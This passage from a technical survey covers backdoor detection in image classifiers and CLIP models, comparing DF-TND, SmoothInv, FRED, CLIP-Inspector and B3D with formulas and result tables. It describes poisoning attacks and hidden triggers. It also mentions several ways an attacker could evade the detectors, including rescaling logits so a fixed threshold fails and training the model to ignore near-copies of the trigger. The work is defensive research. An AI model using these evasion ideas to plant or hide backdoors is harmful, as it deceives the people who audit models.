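The patterns DF-TND recovered support the argument. They showed the shape of the trigger for backdoored ResNet-50 models, whether the search began with a photograph or with noise, but looked like noise for clean models. The recovered triggers often had the wrong color or position, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's convolution operations. A defender can still use them as evidence of a backdoor.

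*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption more directly by adding real triggers to noise images. Several kinds of triggers raised backdoored models' confidence on these images much more than a clean model's.

Mirzaei and colleagues, however, found a larger difference between clean and backdoored models with images that resemble the training data than with noise. Their white-box detector was 90.7% accurate with a small set of clean images from the model's task. Its accuracy fell to 79.4% when it used distorted photographs from another dataset instead.

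Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, extend the idea with HTell, a detector that feeds random numbers directly into the last part of the network instead of using images. It then checks whether one class receives unusually high probabilities. They argue that a backdoor enlarges the region of internal activations that the model assigns to the target class, so random points are more likely to land there. After calibration on other models whose status was known, HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and falsely flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones. Random inputs can thus reveal a lot about a backdoor, but this result doesn't validate DF-TND's particular search.

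### From one image per class to none

Wang and colleagues report most results as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Images | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-TND | 5 per class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
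| DL-TND | 2 per class | 0.98 | – |
| DL-TND | 1 per class | 0.96 | – |
| DF-TND | Clean photographs as seeds | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DF-TND | Random noise as seeds | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the two DF-TND rows, replacing photographs with noise makes almost no difference. This comparison is fairer than the one between DF-TND with no images, which has an AUC of 0.99, and the detector that uses one image per class, which has an AUC of 0.96. Those are different detectors, and the test of DF-TND was much smaller, with 10 backdoored and 10 clean models. If each model gets one score, there are only 100 pairs to compare, and one pair in the wrong order lowers the AUC by 0.01.

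Another experiment compares the two detectors on backdoors of different strengths. Wang and colleagues weakened the backdoor by poisoning a smaller share of the training data:

| Poisoned share of training data | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 30% | 65% | 82% | 99% |
| AUC of DL-TND | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| AUC of DF-TND | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The detectors are almost equal until the ASR drops to 30%, where DF-TND loses 0.12. This is probably because a trigger that fails on most pictures depends more on the background, which makes noise a poorer substitute for real pictures.

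DF-TND also achieved an AUC of 0.92 on 40 models, 20 of which had a clean-label backdoor. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the correct labels on the poisoned pictures but distorts the pictures so that the network represents them like pictures of another class.

### Setting the threshold

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a defender has to pick one. Wang and colleagues report that any threshold T₂ from 55 to 400 detects more than 85% of the backdoored models and passes more than 90% of the clean ones. They found this wide range by testing models they already knew to be backdoored or clean. Their published code sets a default threshold that the user can change.

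A fixed T₂ is fragile because logits have no natural scale. Dividing all the weights and biases of a model's last layer by 20 leaves every predicted class unchanged, but it reduces a logit rise of 600 to 30, which is below the recommended range. An attacker could do this on purpose, though it would also make the model's probabilities less confident. Differences in architecture or training could also change the scale.

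DL-TND has less of a problem here because a cosine can't exceed 1, but the choice of T₁ still matters. Values between 0.54 and 0.896 guarantee only that it detects more than 76.5% of backdoored models and passes more than 82% of clean ones.

A defender can instead compare the classes of a single model with one another, since rescaling affects them all equally. Wang and colleagues tried this with DL-TND, using the anomaly index with its usual cutoff of 2. False alarms rose from 1 to 18 of the 85 clean models, and missed backdoors rose from 3 to 11 of 85. Much of DL-TND's accuracy therefore depends on a well-chosen T₁, and a defender has no good way to choose it without similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

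*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a data-free detector for defenders in this position. It also starts from random inputs, but for each class it maximizes the margin between that class's logit and the highest other logit. It then tests the margins for an outlier, so the defender doesn't need clean models for reference.

### Much weaker results in later tests

Fu and colleagues tested DF-TND in 2023 while developing FreeEagle. They used 30% of their models to set a threshold with at most 5% false alarms, then measured how many of the other backdoored models it detected:

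| Model and dataset | Patch trigger, all classes | Filter trigger, all classes | Patch trigger, chosen source classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 20-class ImageNet | 76% | 90% | 18% |
| GoogLeNet, traffic signs | 23% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seven-layer network, MNIST | 5% | 0% | 4% |

Across all the models and attacks tested, DF-TND detected 11% of the backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate. Neural Cleanse, which had access to clean images, detected 28% at the same false-alarm rate.

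The last column shows a limit of the noise argument. Here the trigger works only on pictures from source classes that the attacker picked. The attacker also stamps it on pictures from other classes and keeps their correct labels, which trains the model to ignore the trigger there. The trigger's effect now depends on the picture underneath, and noise doesn't belong to any source class. DF-TND also detected none of the models with a natural trigger, such as a green meadow behind a sheep.

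DF-TND's success with the filter trigger is harder to explain. The trigger makes the whole image look like a vintage photograph, which a small patch on noise can't reproduce, yet DF-TND detected 90% of these backdoors in ResNet-50. Perhaps DF-TND only has to activate the right neurons, not reproduce the trigger.

Fu and colleagues suggest that DF-TND works better on deeper networks because deeper networks allow better image reconstructions. This would help explain the high AUC reported in 2020, when the example reconstructions came from ResNet-50 models. But each architecture in the table has its own dataset, so the datasets could also explain the difference.

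Two studies from 2026 found low detection rates. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), DF-TND detected 22.4% of 1,200 backdoored models and falsely flagged 10.5% of 210 clean ones. In the HTell study, it detected 7.3% of 1,350 backdoored models and falsely flagged 9.1% of 232 clean ones, which is no better than flagging models at random. The HTell study tuned each detector's thresholds separately for every combination of architecture and dataset, so a badly chosen T₂ is unlikely to be the main cause of this result.

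The exact figures are less trustworthy. On models for TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the detection rate was 26.8% in one study and 0.7% in the other, although both tested 280 backdoored models. Both studies report running DF-TND only for the suspected target class to save time. DF-TND's published objective has no target class, so both studies may have tested a different version.

Newer data-free detectors also have trouble outside their original tests. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) covers more than 30,000 models and reports that existing data-free methods fail on most pre-trained ones.

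## SmoothInv, FRED and CLIP-Inspector: one image, better synthetic images, unrelated images

DF-TND's low detection rates in later tests suggest that random noise is often a poor substitute for photographs. Three other white-box methods use better images. SmoothInv uses one clean photograph, FRED uses improved reconstructions, and CLIP-Inspector, the only complete detector of the three, uses unrelated photographs.

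### SmoothInv: averaging over noise

When Neural Cleanse searches with thousands of images, the stamp has to work on nearly all of them, which rules out most changes other than the trigger. A search on one image usually finds an adversarial perturbation instead, because that is easier to find. This is a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes the model misclassify that particular image. Clean models can be fooled this way too, so finding such a pattern doesn't indicate whether a model has a backdoor.

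Sun and Kolter, who presented SmoothInv in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, block this easy solution with noise. They add random noise to the image N times and average the model's outputs:

G(x) = (1/N) Σ from i = 1 to N of F(x + nᵢ)

F(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, and each nᵢ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They use 40 samples, though 10 are usually enough. For a target class t, they then look for a perturbation p that

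minimizes −log G(x + p)ₜ, subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε

The L2 norm ‖p‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Each of the 400 steps follows the gradient of G and then shrinks p if its norm exceeds the budget ε. The method uses no mask and has no λ to tune.

An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, which the noise disturbs. Averaging the gradient over noise samples mostly cancels steps that help with only one sample and keeps steps toward the trigger, which help with nearly all of them. Earlier research found that the gradients of noise-resistant classifiers point toward recognizable features of a class, and in a backdoored model the trigger is one of the target class's features.

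The trigger can still work under noise that ruins ordinary classification. In a 1,000-class ImageNet model with a nine-pixel trigger, noise with σ = 0.25 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) cut the accuracy from 69.3% to 2.8%, but the ASR only fell from 99.3% to 94.9%. The search can use the smoothed model despite its low accuracy because it only needs the model to respond to the trigger.

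Sun and Kolter also tried cleaning each noisy image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. This kept the accuracy at 63.1% but reduced the ASR to 87.7%. At σ = 0.5, the ASR was 1.7% with the denoiser and 40.1% without it, probably because the denoiser erases the tiny trigger along with the noise. One search with the denoiser and ten noise samples took 340 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for a search without smoothing.

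### How close the recovered triggers come

The main test covered four backdoored models, with ten random starting images for each. The table gives the ASR of the recovered triggers when the defender knows the target class.

| Model and trigger | Real trigger | Neural Cleanse | Plain search, no smoothing | SmoothInv with denoiser | SmoothInv without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, polygon | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
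| Two-class ImageNet, 30×30 square | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet, nine pixels | 99.3% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, one pixel | 79.7% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 99.5% |

SmoothInv's figures somewhat overstate its performance, because Sun and Kolter kept the best of eight settings for each starting image. Smoothing helped most with the polygon trigger. For the one-pixel trigger, even the search without smoothing found a trigger more effective than the real one.

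TrojAI is a US government research program that produced large collections of clean and backdoored models. Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on only one of these models, a 38-class model drawn at random from those with polygon triggers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the program's rounds, so one success is weak evidence of how SmoothInv would do on the other models.

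Sun and Kolter judged by eye how closely the recovered triggers resembled the real ones. On the TrojAI model, SmoothInv produced a concentrated region of green pixels, like the polygon, and placed it on the foreground object, as the attacker had. For the square trigger, it produced scattered patches of red, green and blue, all colors found in the square. For the two smallest triggers, it produced high-contrast white pixels in the correct corner.

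These are useful clues to a trigger's color and location, but they aren't copies of the trigger. The real polygon changes an image by an average L2 norm of 47.5, while SmoothInv's largest budget in this test was 10.

### Finding the target class takes more than one image

A defender who doesn't know the target class has to run SmoothInv for every class, then add each recovered perturbation to other clean images and measure its ASR. They can't compare trigger sizes instead, because every class has the same budget. In all four models, only the target class's perturbation worked well on other images.

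One image is therefore enough to reconstruct a trigger, but identifying the target class requires several. With the denoiser, each search takes 340 seconds, so a 1,000-class model would need about 94 hours, though much less without it. Sun and Kolter leave detection to future work and report no tests on clean models, so SmoothInv's false-alarm rate is unknown.

SmoothInv works only for patch triggers, and fails on image warping and photo filters. It withstood an attack that Sun and Kolter designed against it, in which the trigger was a 10×10 patch of Gaussian noise. The denoiser erased this trigger completely, but without the denoiser, SmoothInv recovered perturbations with an average ASR of 65% at a budget of 10 and 91% at a budget of 20.

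### FRED: why realistic images aren't enough

To avoid noise-like reconstructions such as DeepInspect's, the later technique GMI searches only among images that a GAN's generator can produce. The defender trains the generator on similar public images, such as Chinese traffic signs for a German traffic-sign model, then searches for a code z whose image G(z) the classifier assigns to the desired class.

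In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Si Chen and colleagues used such images to remove backdoors with I-BAU, which alternates between finding a perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many of the images as possible and retraining the model to label the perturbed images correctly. With a stronger generator, the images looked almost perfect, but the ASR after removal was still, on average, more than ten times as high as with real images.

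They traced the gap to two kinds of instability. One is that small changes to a synthetic image easily change the model's prediction, so I-BAU finds a weak perturbation unrelated to the trigger and trains the model to ignore that instead. The perturbations it found had a norm of 41.4 on real images but only 32.2 on GMI's synthetic images. This instability should also affect detection, since Neural Cleanse relies on clean classes needing large changes.

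The other problem is that the model fits synthetic images less closely than its own training images, so retraining on synthetic images changes the weights more than it should and the model loses accuracy.

FRED adds a loss for each problem:

- Data-perturbation loss: L_dp = −cos( f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ) )
- Model-perturbation loss: L_mp = ‖∇_θ ℓ(f(G(z)), y)‖₁

In the first, f gives the model's logits and δ is a perturbation shared by a batch of images. FRED keeps adjusting δ to change the logits as much as possible, while adjusting the images to reduce that change. The second is the size of the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the model's weights θ, where y is the intended class. It is near zero for most of the original training images.

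On a traffic-sign model with a square trigger, the two losses together reduced the ASR after removal from 10.1% to 5.9% and raised accuracy from 86.5% to 94.5%.

Another risk was that images reconstructed for the target class would contain the trigger, in which case retraining on them would strengthen the backdoor. Si Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize triggers and found none in FRED's images. They argue that a generator trained properly on clean images can't produce a trigger.

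### What removal achieves with synthetic images

The averages below are calculated from their results for eight attacks on traffic-sign models. The defender used 20 images per class, except in the last row, where they used the entire outside dataset.

| Images used for removal | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before removal) | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| Real training images | 4.5% | 96.6% |
| FRED | 7.1% | 93.0% |
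| GMI | 21.9% | 88.1% |
| DeepInspect's type of reconstruction | 25.9% | 62.8% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 32.0% | 63.2% |

FRED's images work nearly as well as real ones for removing triggers. On average, ASR is 2.6 points higher and accuracy 3.6 points lower than with real images, but removal fails in some cases. When the attacker blended a trigger into the whole image, removal left an ASR of 22% with FRED's images and 8% with real ones. For the same kind of attack on a face-recognition model, the ASR after removal was 52% with FRED's images and 44% with real ones.

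These results all measure backdoor removal, which assumes that the model has a backdoor. The closest evidence about detection comes from a test in which Si Chen and colleagues gave the images to Neural Cleanse, which has to recover a trigger before it can remove the backdoor. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10 models, the ASR after removal averaged 15% with FRED's images, 16% with real images and 74% with the type of images DeepInspect uses. FRED's images would probably also help in searching for unknown backdoors, but the paper reports no anomaly indices or false-alarm rates.

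FRED also needs a sizable outside dataset to train its generator. For one CIFAR-10 model, the ASR after removal was 2% to 5% with two of the outside datasets but 24% with Caltech-256, the smallest dataset, with about 30,600 images.

A few real images make FRED more effective. On a face-recognition model, backdoor removal with one real image per class left an ASR of 35% and an accuracy of 44%. Adding 20 FRED images per class reduced the ASR to zero and raised the accuracy to 86%. Twenty real images per class gave the same accuracy and an ASR of 3%.

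Synthetic data has since worked for larger models. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that 250,000 synthetic image-caption pairs cleaned a backdoored CLIP model about as well as real pairs did, though accuracy on clean inputs was slightly lower. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses a generative model for the trigger instead of the images. It needs no data and searches the latent space of a pre-trained diffusion model, because a search over raw pixels can return an adversarial perturbation rather than the trigger.

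### CLIP-Inspector: a backdoor in the prompts

CLIP has an image network and a text network, which turn pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new task by learning part of these phrases, as numbers instead of words, while both networks stay fixed. In the version relevant here, a small added network generates the learned part from the picture.

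*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who provides the tuning can hide a backdoor in the small network. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that alters the generated phrases so that the target class becomes the best match. The ASR exceeded 99% in most cases, and the trigger also worked on classes and datasets that the attacker hadn't used.

This reach makes the attack more dangerous, but it also helps the defender. If the trigger works on pictures of almost anything, pictures of almost anything can expose it. CLIP-Inspector, by Jindal and colleagues, relies on this. For each candidate class c, it looks for one perturbation δ that

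minimizes −(1/|D|) Σ over x in D of [ s_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of s_k(x + δ) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

D is the set of unrelated images, and s_c is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class c. The bound limits the change in each color value to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Unlike Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector fixes the perturbation's maximum size and measures how well the perturbation works.

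The part in square brackets is the margin, which is class c's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If those scores are 0.30 and 0.27, the margin is 0.03. Raising both scores equally doesn't increase the margin, so the search has to find a change that favors c. In tests on BadCLIP models, the margin loss produced triggers with an ASR of 91%, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for maximizing s_c alone.

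After one pass through the images, in 32 steps, CLIP-Inspector measures the perturbation's ASR on other unrelated images. It then scores the class:

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the class is above the average of all candidate classes. A target class should have a high ASR and a low loss, and both raise its score. CLIP-Inspector standardizes the scores S(c) in the same way and flags the model if the highest standardized score is at least 2.

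As with DeepInspect, the cutoff of 2 looks too low. If scores were independent and normally distributed, it would cause a false alarm in 68% of clean models with 50 classes. Yet CLIP-Inspector flagged only one of ten clean models. This may be because Jindal and colleagues disregard a score if the recovered trigger's ASR is below 50%, a rule they mention only in their supplement. Few triggers recovered for clean classes would reach that rate.

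### Results on 50 models

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten datasets. Besides BadCLIP, the attacks used visible noise blended into the image, faint changes to about 3% of its pixels, and slight warping. They compared CLIP-Inspector with Neural Cleanse and with Pixel Backdoor, which looks for a trigger that changes few pixels.

| Detector | AUC | Target classes found, out of 40 | Other classes flagged | Time for 50 classes |
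|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 | Under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. It missed backdoors in a texture model and a satellite-image model, and falsely flagged a clean aircraft model. Jindal and colleagues attribute these errors to the similarity of the classes in these datasets, which CLIP also has trouble distinguishing on clean images. Forty of the models had backdoors, so flagging every model would have given 80% accuracy. The AUC is therefore more informative than accuracy. Ten clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

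The comparison favors CLIP-Inspector because none of the four attacks used a small solid patch, the kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The defender also had a list of at most 50 candidate classes that always included the target. Without such a list, scanning a 1,000-class model could take up to 20 hours.

On the BadCLIP models, triggers recovered from unrelated photographs had an average ASR of 95.3%, only slightly below the 98.6% for images from the task itself. The number of images mattered more, as the ASR fell to 89% with 500 unrelated images and 60% with 100.

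Jindal and colleagues also tried an attack in which the model learns to ignore near-copies of the trigger. This reduced the attacker's own ASR from 99% to 64%. They count eight of these ten backdoors as detected, and exclude one model because its recovered trigger had an ASR of 31%. But they count another model as detected even though its recovered trigger had an ASR of 32%, so only seven would count under their 50% rule.

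### What the images have to supply

SmoothInv may need little more than a background on which the trigger works. On the model with the nine-pixel trigger, all-white and all-black starting images both produced perturbations with an ASR of 100%. Two photographs with busy top-left corners, where the trigger belongs, gave 82% and 75%. Natural detail was therefore unnecessary on this model and may have hindered the inversion. The starting image probably matters more for the TrojAI model, because its trigger works only on certain classes.

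CLIP-Inspector needs varied images because a perturbation that works on 1,000 different images is less likely to exploit the quirks of a few. The images need no labels and don't have to show any of the model's classes, but the trigger does have to work on them. An attacker might evade detection by training the model to ignore the trigger on images from outside the task, which Jindal and colleagues didn't test.

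Backdoor removal has the strictest image requirements because the defender retrains the model on the images, which need correct labels and recognizable features of their classes. Unrelated images lack both, so Si Chen and colleagues had to label them with the backdoored model's own predictions, which left some classes with few or no images. Retraining face-recognition models on these images reduced accuracy from about 92% to between 2% and 6%.

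Even CLIP-Inspector's repair step uses labeled images from the task. Retraining on those images with the recovered trigger added reduced the average ASR from 84% to 6%, while retraining on the same kind of images without the trigger left it at 65%.

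## B3D: searching with class probabilities instead of gradients

DeepInspect, DF-TND and the three methods after them all need the model's weights. B3D ("black-box backdoor detection"), which Dong and colleagues designed in 2021, needs only the probabilities that the model returns for each image. Like Neural Cleanse, it runs one search per class and looks for an unusually small mask, and it uses the same stamping formula and objective. It differs in how it works out which changes to the mask and pattern would lower the objective.

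Estimating a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time is too slow, because a single gradient takes about 6,100 queries for a small color image. B3D instead tries 100 random stamps on each image and shifts its search toward the ones that worked.

### A distribution over stamps

For a candidate class c, let F(m, p) be the objective that Neural Cleanse minimizes, the cross-entropy plus the size penalty λ · |m|, summed over the clean images. The defender can compute F for any stamp from the returned probabilities, but not from labels alone. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, make the same distinction between B3D, which assumes that the model outputs class probabilities, and AEVA, which uses only the predicted label. A model that rounds small probabilities to zero would also cause trouble, because the cross-entropy is infinite when the returned probability of c is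 zero.

Neural Cleanse adjusts one mask and one pattern. B3D adjusts a probability distribution from which it draws many masks and patterns. The distribution has a parameter θ_m for each mask pixel and a parameter θ_p for each color value of the pattern:

m ~ Bernoulli(g(θ_m))

p = g(p′), where p′ ~ Normal(θ_p, σ²)

g(θ) = ½ (tanh θ + 1)

The function g squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, g(0) is 0.5, g(1) is 0.88 and g(−1) is 0.12. B3D sets each mask pixel to 1 with probability g(θ_m) and to 0 otherwise, so a drawn mask either covers a pixel completely or leaves it unchanged. Colors can take any value in the valid range, so B3D draws them from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ of 0.1 and squashes the result into that range.

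The search then minimizes the average loss over all the stamps that the distribution could produce:

J(θ_m, θ_p) = E[ F(m, p) ]

J changes smoothly as the weighting of the coins changes, so it has a slope that the search can follow. F has no slope with respect to an on-or-off pixel, because the pixel can only be 0 or 1.

### Deriving the two gradient estimates

Consider only the mask for now, and write π(m) for the probability of drawing mask m. The average loss is the sum over all possible masks of π(m) · F(m). Only π depends on θ, so

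∇J = Σ F(m) · ∇π(m)

This isn't useful yet, because a 32×32 mask has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values and nobody can sum over them. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π · ∇ log π:

∇J = Σ π(m) · F(m) · ∇ log π(m) = E[ F(m) · ∇ log π(m) ]

The sum is now an average over masks drawn from the distribution, so the defender can estimate it by sampling masks. This requires evaluating F but not differentiating the model. Statisticians call ∇ log π the score, which is unrelated to the scores a classifier gives its classes. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces this estimator to the 1960s and notes that it works for discrete variables and for any kind of black box.

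For one mask pixel with g = g(θ_m),

log π(m) = m · log g + (1 − m) · log(1 − g)

Its derivative with respect to g is m/g − (1 − m)/(1 − g), which simplifies to (m − g) / (g(1 − g)). The chain rule then requires the derivative of g with respect to θ_m. Since tanh θ = 2g − 1 and the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²,

g′ = ½ (1 − (2g − 1)²) = 2g(1 − g)

Multiplying the two cancels g(1 − g) and leaves the score:

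∇ log π(m) = 2(m − g)

The 2 comes from using tanh as the squashing function. The score is positive when the pixel is on and negative when it's off, and it averages zero.

The score is easier to derive for the pattern. The logarithm of a Gaussian's density is −(p′ − θ_p)² / (2σ²) plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to θ_p is the score, (p′ − θ_p) / σ². If the defender draws p′ as θ_p + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, the score is ε/σ. The squashing comes after the draw, so it doesn't affect the score.

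With k draws for each, the estimates are

slope for θ_m ≈ (1/k) Σ over j of F(m_j, g(θ_p)) · 2(m_j − g(θ_m))

slope for θ_p ≈ (1/(kσ)) Σ over j of F(g(θ_m), g(θ_p + σε_j)) · ε_j

These formulas are approximate. An exact estimate would sample masks and patterns together, but B3D holds the pattern at its central value while it varies the mask, and vice versa. This adds little error to the first formula because σ is small. The second formula is less accurate because, while the mask probabilities are near 50%, g(θ_m) is a half-transparent stamp, which the distribution can never produce. That error should shrink as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

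In each step, B3D picks a small batch of images, draws 50 masks and 50 patterns to try on it, and passes both estimates to Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. It adjusts λ as Neural Cleanse does. Dong and colleagues found similar results with 20 to 100 draws. With too few draws, the estimates vary so much that the search becomes unstable.

### One update on a three-pixel mask

Take an imaginary image of three pixels in which the backdoor responds to the first. All the losses here are invented. The search begins with θ_m = 0 for every pixel, so each coin is fair, and λ is 0.2. Suppose the defender draws four masks:

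| Mask drawn | Cross-entropy | Size penalty | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

At g = 0.5, the score 2(m − g) is +1 for a pixel that is on and −1 for one that is off. The three slopes are therefore

pixel 1: (0.5 − 2.4 − 2.4 + 0.8) / 4 = −0.875

pixel 2: (−0.5 + 2.4 − 2.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.075

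pixel 3: (−0.5 − 2.4 + 2.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.075

The search moves against the slope, so it raises θ_m for the first pixel and lowers it for the others. Adam's first step is about the same size for every parameter, however steep the slope. With a learning rate of 0.05, the parameters become 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, and the probabilities become 52.5%, 47.5% and 47.5%. Over many steps, the first pixel's parameter keeps rising, while the slopes for the other two are weak and often change sign with the random draws.

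Each pixel was on in half of these four draws. Suppose the second pixel were on in three of the four, and every loss were 5 higher because the batch was harder. That pixel's scores would then sum to +2 instead of zero, which adds 5 × 2/4 = 2.5 to a slope that should be about 0.075. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average loss, from every F before multiplying. Because the score averages zero, this reduces the noise without introducing an error, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* recommends it over the estimator without a baseline.

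The published B3D algorithm has no baseline. The size penalty is the same for all 50 draws in the pattern estimate, so it adds only noise. Noise also tends to grow with the number of parameters, and a CIFAR-10 mask has 1,024 to estimate from 50 draws. A single estimate is therefore poor, and the search depends on Adam to average estimates over many steps.

### Why B3D doesn't use natural gradients

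B3D adapts natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods from *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011). Like B3D, NES searches by updating a distribution, but it learns the Gaussian's width, σ, as well as its center. The Gaussian has to narrow to locate an optimum precisely, but plain gradient updates grow in proportion to 1/σ as it narrows. Eventually an update overshoots and the search has to start over.

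Wierstra and colleagues solve this with the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the distribution instead of the parameters. They compute it by multiplying the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For a single parameter, the Fisher information is the average squared score.

B3D never changes σ, so the pattern search doesn't have this problem. Its Fisher information is a constant 1/σ², and dividing by a constant leaves the direction of the step unchanged. (The appendix to the B3D paper gives the value as 1, but its conclusion is still correct.)

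The natural gradient divides each mask pixel's update by the average of 4(m − g)², which is 4g(1 − g). This average is 1 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.04 when g is 0.99, which makes the update 25 times larger. At g = 0.99, one draw in a hundred turns the pixel off, and the score for that draw is −1.98 with the plain gradient and −50 with the natural one. The search is supposed to drive every probability toward 0 or 1, so natural gradients would make it less stable as it neared completion. Dong and colleagues therefore use plain gradients.

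Plain gradients have a drawback too. For a mask pixel, the average gradient is 2g(1 − g) times the difference in loss between having the pixel on and off. That factor is 0.5 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when g is 0.01, so a pixel that the search has wrongly turned off is only weakly pushed back on. The natural gradient would keep the factor at 0.5 for every g, but it would be far noisier.

### B3D-SS: making images by query

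B3D needs clean images, and Dong and colleagues used whole test sets. Their variant B3D-SS (for "synthetic samples") replaces these with images that the defender makes. They say the classifier must assign these images to the target class when the real trigger is added, and few other small stamps should have the same effect, or the search might settle on one of those.

The images also have to be spread over all the classes. Otherwise the search returns an almost empty mask for whichever class the model assigns to noise, and the detector reports a backdoor in that class.

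B3D-SS prevents this by making a fixed number of images for each class. It starts each one from random pixel values and pushes it toward its class c with the same kind of estimate as for the pattern:

x ← x − η · (1/(kσ)) Σ over j of ℓ(c, f(x + σδ_j)) · δ_j

Here η is the learning rate and each δ_j is fresh Gaussian noise. (The printed formula omits the σ inside f, almost certainly by mistake.) The defender queries the model on k slightly noisy copies of the image, then moves the image toward the noise that made class c more probable. This inverts the model without gradients, which DeepInspect would need to do to be truly black-box.

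The procedure started from uniform noise and made 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and for the German traffic signs. It failed on ImageNet, and Dong and colleagues attribute the poor results to the higher dimension of the images. The ImageNet images have 150,528 color values each, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. This explanation is plausible, since the search has to find a useful direction among far more possibilities.

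For ImageNet, the paper therefore used 1,000 images from BigGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs. This weakens the claim that the method works without clean data, because the best-known version of BigGAN was trained on ImageNet itself. The paper doesn't specify which version it used. A defender with a model for an unusual task, such as reading medical scans, may not have a suitable generator.

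Synthetic images also make the recovered triggers larger. For CIFAR-10 models with a one-pixel trigger, the mask for the target class averaged 0.8 with B3D and 3.7 with B3D-SS. Masks for clean classes usually measure 30 or more, so 3.7 still stands out, but by less.

### The test on 572 models

Dong and colleagues trained far more models than the authors of DeepInspect had:

| Dataset | Clean models | Backdoored models | Triggers |
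|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 150 | 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 pixels |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 129 | 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 pixels |
| Ten-class ImageNet | 50 | 150 | Three patterns of 15×15 pixels |

All the models are ResNet-18 networks. The backdoors come from the BadNets method, and for CIFAR-10 the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data with triggers of random color and position. Every target class appears equally often.

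Besides Neural Cleanse, the comparison includes TABOR, which also uses gradients but adds further penalties to the objective. Both methods and B3D received the same clean test images, between 500 and 12,630 depending on the dataset.

All four detectors use the anomaly index, plus a second rule that flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median. Dong and colleagues added this rule because the index performs poorly with few classes, and they applied it to Neural Cleanse too, for a fair comparison. The second rule catches backdoors that the index misses but can't prevent the index's false alarms.

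On CIFAR-10, B3D and B3D-SS each classified 97.5% of the models correctly, compared with 95.5% for TABOR and 95.0% for Neural Cleanse. On ImageNet, B3D and Neural Cleanse both scored 96.0%, B3D-SS scored 95.5% and TABOR scored 95.0%. All the detectors scored 100% on the traffic signs. Dong and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger number of classes, since having more mask sizes makes an outlier easier to recognize.

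It's surprising that B3D does as well without gradients as Neural Cleanse does with them. But about three-quarters of the models have backdoors, so flagging every model would be right about 75% of the time. B3D's lead on CIFAR-10 is only five models out of 200, and it comes entirely from fewer false alarms. Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of the 50 clean models and missed 2 of the 150 backdoored ones, while B3D flagged 2 and missed 3.

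### Why an on-or-off mask raises fewer false alarms

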